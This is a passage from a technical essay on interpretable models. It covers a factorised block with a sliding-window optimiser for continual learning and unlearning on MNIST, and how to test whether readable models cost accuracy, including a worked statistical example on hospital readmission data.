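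The builder must choose the band's width and speed. On Split MNIST, Vogel used a band 15 columns wide that moved a quarter of a column per update, so each column could change during about 60 updates. A narrower or faster band may leave too little time to learn a column, while a wider or slower one exposes each column to new data for longer. A band that moves too fast also reaches the last column before training ends, unless the builder adds more columns.

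The optimiser can also record which columns each batch changed, provided the batches come in the same order on every pass through the data and the band returns to the left at the start of each pass. Suppose the band is three columns wide and moves half a column per batch. Batches 1 and 2 then change columns 1 to 3, batches 3 and 4 change columns 2 to 4, and so on. Deleting what the block learned from batch 3 means removing columns 2 to 4, which also removes part of what it learned from neighbouring batches.

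Adding new columns can change predictions that depend on a frozen column, because the new columns compete with the old ones in the search. With only the columns (1,0) and (0,1), the toy block labels the image (1,0) correctly after one step, but with (1,1) added, it needs four steps.

### Learning the digits two at a time

Split MNIST divides the digits into five pairs, and the model finishes training on one pair before it sees the next. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) defines three versions of the task so that results can be compared. In the easiest, the model is told at test time which pair an image belongs to, and the paper's ordinary MLP scored 87.19%. In the hardest, the model has to choose among all ten digits without being told the pair, and the MLP scored 19.90%, about what a model would score if it recognised only 8s and 9s, the last pair.

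Vogel used the hardest version. His MLP had 1,357 hidden units, and his PFC block had 1,357 non-negative columns.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Joint training on all ten digits | 97.94 |
| Replay of stored images, also used as examples at test time | 94.57 |
| PFC with the sliding window | 93.73 |
| Replay of generated images | 90.79–91.79 |
| PFC, ordinary optimiser | 67.07 |
| Vogel's MLP | 40.11 |
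| van de Ven and Tolias's MLP | 19.90 |

The joint-training and replay figures also come from van de Ven and Tolias, who averaged each result over 20 runs. Replay means mixing old examples, or imitations of them, into the training data for a new task. Their method that replayed stored images kept up to 2,000.

Pictures of the columns help explain why the ordinary block lost accuracy. After the first pair of digits, the columns looked like 0s, 1s or noise. By the fifth pair, many of the 0s and 1s had faded, although a few had hardly changed. Weight decay may have contributed, since it pulls every weight towards zero at each update, including weights in columns that the new digits never use.

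With the window, the columns learned from each pair showed only the two digits in that pair. The block then resembles five small dictionaries side by side, and the label depends on which of them the search uses. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) similarly explains that classifiers that learn a separate generative model of each class avoid catastrophic forgetting because learning a new class does not change the other models.

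### How much the window explains

Vogel describes his method as free of replay, and it never trains on images from an earlier pair. Old images still influence training, though, because he decided when to move to the next pair by measuring the loss on validation images from every pair so far. About 7,200 of the roughly 9,000 validation images belong to the first four pairs. Someone who can keep that many old images could also replay them, and the replay method with stored images needed only 2,000.

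The validation images clearly mattered for the ordinary block. It trained on 8s and 9s for only one pass through the data, apparently because further training would have reduced accuracy on the earlier digits more than it improved accuracy on the new ones. The images probably mattered less with the window, since the old columns could no longer change, but Vogel did not measure this. A stricter test would fix the number of updates for each pair of digits in advance, as Van de Ven and Tolias did with 2,000 updates per pair.

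Vogel also adjusted the window's speed until training finished before the columns ran out. With a real stream of data, the builder may not know how much training remains and would have to add columns as needed.

The MLP had no comparable protection. Vogel writes that the MLP's modelling assumptions appear to be incompatible with the window, but he reports no attempt to combine them. A programmer could freeze hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This might work less well than in the PFC block, because a hidden unit trained on 8s can respond to a 3 however well the older units recognise it. In the block, older columns that reconstruct the 3 leave little for the newer ones to add. This is a plausible advantage of factorisation, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

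Other researchers have reduced forgetting in ordinary networks by working with individual units. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) selects units by their estimated importance, without storing any examples. On CIFAR-100, it came within 2.7 points of the strongest replay method in its comparison, which scored 57.40%. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) changes the activation function instead, and reports that wider networks forget less. An MLP with some protection against forgetting would be a more informative baseline than one with none.

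Simple readable models would also be useful baselines. The order of the examples doesn't affect k-NN, so it would score the same on Split MNIST as on ordinary MNIST, between 94.4% and 96.9%. A classifier that stores only the average image of each digit and chooses the closest needs just ten vectors and scores about 82%, well above the PFC block without the window.

### Recent results on similar tasks

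Newer studies confirm that Split MNIST is difficult without replay. EWC and SI, two standard methods in the table, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Work | No protection | EWC | SI | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Ven and Tolias | 19.90 | 20.01 | – | 90.79–91.79 |
| *Task-Focused Consolidation with Spaced Recall* (2025) | 10.28 | 20.37 | 32.58 | 90.44 |
| *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) | 18.7 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 85.9 |

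SI's accuracy doubles from one study to the other, so small differences between published figures mean little. But Vogel's 93.73% is far above every EWC and SI result here. It is also slightly above the 91.6% that *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reports for replay over six runs with 1,000 stored images. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and Kavehei, 2025) reports over 70% for a network that activates a different subset of its units for each input.

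In *Context Channel Capacity*, a test traced one method's 92.4% score entirely to its starting weights, which earlier training had prepared for this kind of problem. The method had appeared to reach that score by adapting to each new task. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) comes close to joint training without storing old images, but the label "no stored data" can be misleading because the method generates imitations of those images and replays them.

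The readable method most similar to the windowed block is probably a map of prototypes. *SatSOM* (Urbanik and Gajewski, 2025) arranges 10,000 prototypes in a grid, and each training image pulls the nearest prototype and its neighbours towards itself. Every prototype has its own learning rate, which falls as the prototype is used. New classes therefore mostly change prototypes that have learned little so far, and there is no need to set a window speed in advance. Vogel suggests similar learning rates for individual columns as future work.

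Urbanik and Gajewski presented the classes one at a time and each image only once, without replay. On Fashion-MNIST, the map scored 76.98% and k-NN scored 85.03%. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the map scored 90.06% and k-NN scored 96.05%. An ordinary map without the falling learning rates scored 32.07% and 23.65% on the same two datasets. So protecting used prototypes also made a large difference in a model that does no factorisation.

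None of this shows that the window would work on harder images. *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) reports 32.28% on CIFAR-100 and 24.43% on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet with no stored examples, and presents these as strong results.

### Training on sorted digits

Vogel's second experiment presents the training images in label order, from the 0s to the 9s. The model goes through this sequence repeatedly, so every digit reappears, unlike in Split MNIST. The window returns to the left at the start of each pass. The MLP has 2,600 hidden units, and each block uses 2,600 columns.

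| Model | Shuffled images (%) | Sorted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 97.91 | 84.92 |
| PFC, ordinary optimiser | 97.88 | 88.19 |
| PFC with the sliding window | 96.02 | 96.06 |

With the window, the order of the images makes almost no difference. Each digit gets roughly 260 columns of its own, and batches far apart in the sequence can't overwrite each other's columns. The window lowers accuracy by about 1.9 points when the images are shuffled.

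The practical benefit is less obvious. Anyone who can go through the same sorted images many times can usually shuffle them, and both ordinary models then reach about 97.9%. The window would help most when the data must stay in order, such as when they come from a sensor, but such data seldom repeat in exactly the same sequence.

The smaller gap, between the ordinary block and the MLP, is harder to interpret because Vogel does not report how many learning rates he tried for each. The MLP did best on sorted images with a rate of 0.0000005, while the block used 0.002.

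### Deleting the columns of mislabelled batches

For the deletion experiment, Vogel shuffled the images once and kept the same order on every pass. He then corrupted batches 500 to 800 (301 of the 1,020 batches, or about 15,000 images) by raising each label by one, so 3s became 4s and 9s became 0s.

A block trained with the window on these data scored 83.81% on the test set. According to the record, the window had covered columns 1,250 to 2,050 during the bad batches. Setting those 800 columns to zero raised accuracy to 92.77% without further training. A block trained from scratch on the correct batches scored 95.35%, so the deletion recovered a little over three quarters of the lost accuracy. This was possible because the remaining columns had learned the same ten digits with the right labels.

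This was a favourable case because all the bad batches were next to each other. The column numbers imply that the window was 50 columns wide and moved 2.5 columns per batch, so each column learned from about 20 consecutive batches. Deleting the columns for even one bad batch therefore damages what the block learned from 38 neighbouring good batches. If mislabelled images were spread evenly through the data, about 51 of them could affect every column, leaving none safe to keep. Real labelling errors are often scattered, as are requests to delete one person's data.

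Zeroing the columns also does not guarantee that all effects of the bad batches are gone, because the other columns trained alongside the deleted ones and may have adapted to them. Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 1, and two columns, one learned from bad labels and one from good, both match it perfectly. The search, starting from zero, gives each column an entry of 0.5. The good column then needs a readout weight of 2 to produce a score of 1 for the right label. After the bad column is removed, the good column's entry rises to 1 and the score rises to 2. The good column's weight would have been 1 if it had trained alone, so the extra weight comes from training alongside the deleted column.

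By *ERASER*'s definition, column deletion is therefore approximate unlearning. Test accuracy can't measure how much influence remains, because deleting good columns also lowers it. But the errors caused by Vogel's corruption would be easy to look for. If the edited block misclassifies 3s as 4s, or 9s as 0s, more often than a block trained without the bad batches, some of their influence has probably survived. It would also help to delete 800 columns from a block trained on correct labels and measure how much the deletion itself lowers accuracy.

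### Exact removal by retraining a part

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method called SISA in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). It divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. Each model receives its shard in slices and saves a copy of its weights before each new slice. To delete an example, one takes the model trained on it, restores the copy saved before the slice that contained it, and retrains from there without the example.

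The method is exact because each example influences only the model for its own shard, a property *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls isolation. The sliding window limits which columns an example can change directly, but all the columns contribute to the same predictions, so the example can still influence the other columns indirectly.

SISA also has drawbacks. *Machine Unlearning* found that accuracy falls as the number of shards grows, especially on complex tasks, and that the savings in retraining disappear when there are too many deletion requests. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that requests affecting several shards at once require a lot of retraining. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) points out that putting examples that are likely to be deleted into the same shard helps. The window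 works best when the bad batches are adjacent for much the same reason. SISA can still remove scattered examples exactly, but this takes more retraining.

Vogel did not compare his method with SISA, although his experiment would suit it. If ten models had each trained on 102 consecutive batches, the corrupted batches would have affected four of them. Discarding those four would have removed the influence of the bad labels without retraining, and left six models trained only on correct labels. The comparison would show whether a single block with deletable columns is more accurate than the remaining models.

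## Deciding whether a readable model costs accuracy

The restrictions that make a PFC block readable lowered its accuracy on MNIST but raised it on CIFAR-10 when the block was wide. Researchers have long argued about which outcome to expect from readable models in general. Someone with a particular dataset can measure how a readable model's accuracy differs, but needs to know which models to compare and how large a difference chance could produce.

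### Why restricting a model might reduce accuracy

The argument for a trade-off is that making a model readable limits the functions it can compute, for instance to weighted sums or shallow decision trees. These are a subset of the functions an unrestricted model can compute, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best of the full set. On this argument, readable models must therefore predict less accurately.

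*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better* describes a scale of transparency. The most transparent model predicts the same value for every case, followed by models with a single predictor. Adding features or interactions makes a model less transparent but lets it represent more functions.

The best function in the smaller set can't beat the best in the larger one, but it may match it, so a readable model need not be less accurate. In the three-image toy problem, a linear classifier with a bias already solves the task. No linear classifier can solve the four-image version, where the task is to detect exactly one lit pixel, but a decision tree that checks one pixel and then the other can, and it is at least as easy to read. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on which readable form the builder chooses.

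The argument also assumes that training finds the best function in the set. But training uses a limited number of examples, and a larger set of functions makes overfitting easier.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Approximation error is the amount by which the best function in the set falls short of the best possible predictor. Estimation error is the further loss from using limited data to choose a function from the set. Restricting the set can only increase the approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it usually reduces the estimation error.

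Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, whose eight combinations are equally common, and we want to predict a number that includes random noise with a variance of 1. A flexible model estimates a separate average for each combination. An additive model estimates a baseline and one effect per column, which is four numbers instead of eight. Suppose the columns interact slightly, so that even the best additive model is wrong by 0.2 for every combination. Its approximation error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, while the flexible model's is zero.

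With least squares and $n$ examples spread evenly over the eight kinds, the expected estimation error is the number of fitted values divided by $n$. The totals, leaving out the noise that neither model can predict, are:

| Examples | Additive model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.02 |

The additive model misrepresents how the columns combine, yet it predicts better with fewer than 100 examples. More data almost eliminates its estimation error but not its approximation error.

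*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) uses the same two errors to show that any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise. It also points out that constraints can make the best function harder to compute, which the table leaves out. For example, one method in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* searches for provably optimal sparse decision trees. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

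### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for a trade-off between accuracy and readability in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He argued that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and compared single decision trees, which a person can follow, with random forests, which combine the votes of too many trees for a person to follow. On a letter-recognition task, the forest reduced the error from about 12% to about 3%. On a diabetes dataset, the difference was only about one percentage point.

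In the same essay, Breiman described the Rashomon effect, which he named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and several of the resulting models may fit almost equally well while suggesting different explanations of the data. Breiman considered this a reason not to read too much into any one model.

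Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same effect. If a dataset allows many nearly equally accurate models, now often called the Rashomon set, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. She also argues that a readable model helps people notice and fix problems in the data, which can make the next version more accurate.

However, a large set may not contain a simple model. Infinitely many MLPs can pick out the images with exactly one lit pixel, but no linear classifier can. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr therefore looked for ways to tell, before searching, whether a simple model is likely to exist. They suggest checking whether several learning methods reach similar accuracy on the data. This is a useful clue and takes little extra work, since a careful builder will fit several methods anyway.

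The more important reply to Rudin is that most of the evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) explains why such tables favour readable models. Swapping two columns loses no information, so there is no spatial or sequential pattern for a neural network to exploit. A model that treats each column separately can then remain competitive, especially on small datasets. In a photograph, a single pixel carries almost no information about the subject, and the useful information is in the relationships among many pixels.

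Meaningful columns can also take a lot of work to prepare, and a readable model may match a black box only because someone spent weeks on its inputs. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) notes that directly interpretable models rely on carefully curated features, and recommends measuring how much preparation it takes to reach a given performance.

*Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* compared 166 neural networks with 120 generalised linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of features, on judging text difficulty. Readable features combined with transparent models generalised best to new kinds of text. The features came from research on what people find hard to process, so using them in effect turned the text into a table with meaningful columns. The result therefore supports careful feature design more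 than it supports extending Rudin's claim from tables to readable models of raw text.

### What comparisons on tables have found

Garouani and colleagues describe an early study in which Johansson and colleagues compared random forests with Chipper, a method that produces an ordered list of rules, on 16 drug-discovery tasks. On average, the two differed by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These limits are not especially reassuring, because a loss of 0.1 in AUC would be a fifth of the range between guessing (0.5) and perfect ranking (1).

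*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both accuracy and whether people understood the models. One task was to predict which students would fail, using 1,044 records of Portuguese students. The other was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales in King County, Washington. In each task, the programme could help or inspect only a quarter of the cases, so the paper also measured precision among the highest-scoring quarter, which is the share of those cases that the model had flagged correctly.

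| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the commoner class | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The best readable model is about one point behind the best black box in overall accuracy on each dataset. For choosing which houses to inspect, XGBoost's precision is seven points higher than the decision tree's, so assessors who inspected 1,000 houses would find about 70 more of the ones they were looking for. The random forest has no such advantage over the tree, so using a black box doesn't automatically improve precision. The student figures are probably too high for every model because two features included information from the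 year being predicted.

In their user study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each person used one black-box model and one readable model. They predicted the model's output for one case and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Their performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model, and they rated the readable ones as more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the feature at its root, even when another feature mattered more.

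This is a useful warning against assuming that people can understand a tree diagram without further explanation. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are just as understandable. Everyone saw a ranking of the model's most important features, so even the opaque model had an explanation. Some people also misunderstood the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the case in front of them. The black box in the survey was the random forest, which was no more precise on either dataset than the best readable model in the survey. The study therefore did not test whether people understood XGBoost, the only model with a clear advantage in precision.

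*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data. It compares 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for two-class problems, on 137 and 79 datasets respectively. Each method had up to 50 attempts at finding good settings for each dataset. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did best overall. It is an additive model that computes a score as

$$\beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

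with a few optional terms for pairs of features. It learns each function $f$ from many small trees, and a reader can plot each one as a curve.

For predicting numbers, there was a clear ranking, with EBM first, followed by a method that searches for short formulas, a neural additive model and a sparse polynomial regression. The accuracy of nearest neighbours varied greatly between datasets and fell when there were many features relative to the number of rows. For classification, EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was clearly behind, but the other methods' results overlapped. Statistics such as the number of rows or the overlap between classes could not reliably predict which classifier would be most accurate, so someone with a new classification problem has to try several.

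The study included no black-box model, so it shows which readable methods to try but not how much accuracy they lose. It cites a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off, but that comparison focused on additive models. Averages can also hide large losses on particular datasets. In the results for XNNTab, logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on the Credit dataset but fell far behind it on Gesture.

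### Stronger reference models for small tables

A readable model can appear as accurate as a black box if the black box chosen for comparison is weak, and black boxes for small tables have recently improved. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new table's training rows as part of its input and predicts labels for the remaining rows without further training. They reported that, on tables with up to 10,000 rows, it predicted more accurately in a few seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

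TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues introduced later in 2025, supports the general picture. Pretrained models did best on the smaller tables. Boosted trees remained strong, and neural networks caught up with them when the researchers tuned the networks for long enough and combined several trained versions. Plain k-NN and linear models ranked near the bottom. These rankings do not show how large the gaps are, since a method that wins by a tenth of a point on every dataset can rank as highly as one that wins by ten points.

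Pretraining also weakens the statistical case for simple models. In the example with eight kinds of case, the additive model did better on small samples because it had fewer numbers to estimate. A pretrained model can represent complicated functions, but it has already learned from other tables which patterns are likely, so it needs less data from the new table. The comparisons by Johansson and Bell predate these models and may therefore understate how much accuracy a readable model would lose today.

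### A procedure for one dataset

The published averages can't tell a builder what readability will cost on a particular problem. The following steps measure it.

1. **Choose the measure and the acceptable loss.** The King County results show that accuracy and precision can give different answers. *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, a set of guidelines for drug discovery, likewise recommends measures suited to the field together with rigorous statistics. It is best to decide how many points readability is worth before seeing any results.
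2. **Fit four models.** These are k-NN, a simple additive model such as EBM, a tuned MLP and a strong reference model. For a small table, the reference should be the better of boosted trees and a pretrained tabular model, chosen on validation data. It shows roughly how much accuracy is available, even if nobody intends to use it.
3. **Repeat the split.** Divide the data into training and test sets at least ten times, use the same divisions for every model, and repeat all tuning inside each training set.
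4. **Compare the gap with the noise.** Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two models, not just one for each model's accuracy.
5. **Decide what people need to read, and who they are.** A doctor may want similar past patients, which k-NN supplies. An auditor may need to see the effect of every feature, which an additive model can show. Someone refused a loan may only need to know what would have changed the decision.
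6. **Only then consider a factorised block.** It makes sense to try one if the MLP clearly beats the simpler readable models and the inputs are non-negative and plausibly made of parts, as sound spectra and word counts are. The overall brightness or loudness must not determine the class, and someone must have time to inspect the columns.

Comparing the four models also helps diagnose the problem. If k-NN beats the additive model, interactions between features probably matter. If the MLP is much less accurate than the reference, the builder should check the MLP's tuning before using it to judge anything else. If the MLP is no better than the additive model, a block designed to match an MLP would offer little benefit on that dataset.

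The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how people will use the predictions. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) quotes the criminologist Greg Ridgeway on a scoring system that used only nine whole-number weights. Ridgeway believed that more readable models often predict less well, but he defended this one because he thought the Los Angeles police would have ignored a more complicated model, however accurate. The paper argues that the loss is often unnecessary, and presents sparse scoring systems that remain accurate.

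### An example with 200 test cases

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, with a dozen measurements each, and wants to predict who will be readmitted. The person building the model would accept a loss of up to two percentage points of accuracy for a readable model. They train four models on 800 patients and test them on the other 200.

| Model | Correct | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
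|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 160 | 80.0 | 74.5–85.5 |
| Additive model | 170 | 85.0 | 80.1–89.9 |
| MLP | 168 | 84.0 | 78.9–89.1 |
| Boosted trees | 176 | 88.0 | 83.5–92.5 |

Each 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or about five points, either side of the accuracy. For the additive model, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/200}$, or 2.5 points.

The boosted trees are three percentage points more accurate than the additive model. As in the MNIST comparison, whether the difference is real depends on how many cases only one of the models gets wrong, and the overlap between their intervals isn't enough to tell. If the additive model alone is wrong for 16 patients and the boosted trees alone for 10, the difference is six patients, with a standard error of about 5.1. Its 95% interval runs from −4 to 16 patients, or −2 to 8 percentage points. If the two models were equally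 accurate, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about one time in three.

This result is consistent with no loss of accuracy, but also with a loss four times as large as the builder would accept, so it does not show that the readable model is as accurate. Anyone who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" can find support for Rudin's position by using a small enough test set.

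Repeating the split helps, though less than it seems to. Suppose that over ten random splits the boosted trees lead by an average of 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Treating the splits as independent gives an interval from 0.8 to 4.0 points, which would make the advantage look real. But the splits reuse the same 1,000 patients, so their results are not independent. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 that replaces the usual variance factor of $1/10$ with

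$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{200}{800} = 0.35$$

where the second term is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. The interval then becomes −0.5 to 5.3 points, so the builder still can't tell whether the loss is below two.

More test patients would help to answer the question. If the models still disagreed on 13% of patients, it would take about 550 test patients for the 95% interval around an observed accuracy gap of three percentage points to exclude zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 1,100.

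If the hospital can't wait for more data, the choice depends on what its doctors need. The additive model shows them how each measurement changes the predicted risk, so they might catch a mistake like the one about patients with asthma and pneumonia. That could be worth more than the two or three points of accuracy that the boosted trees may add. A factorised block would be hard to justify, because the MLP it would replace is no more accurate than the additive model and the hospital's measurements already have names that its doctors understand.
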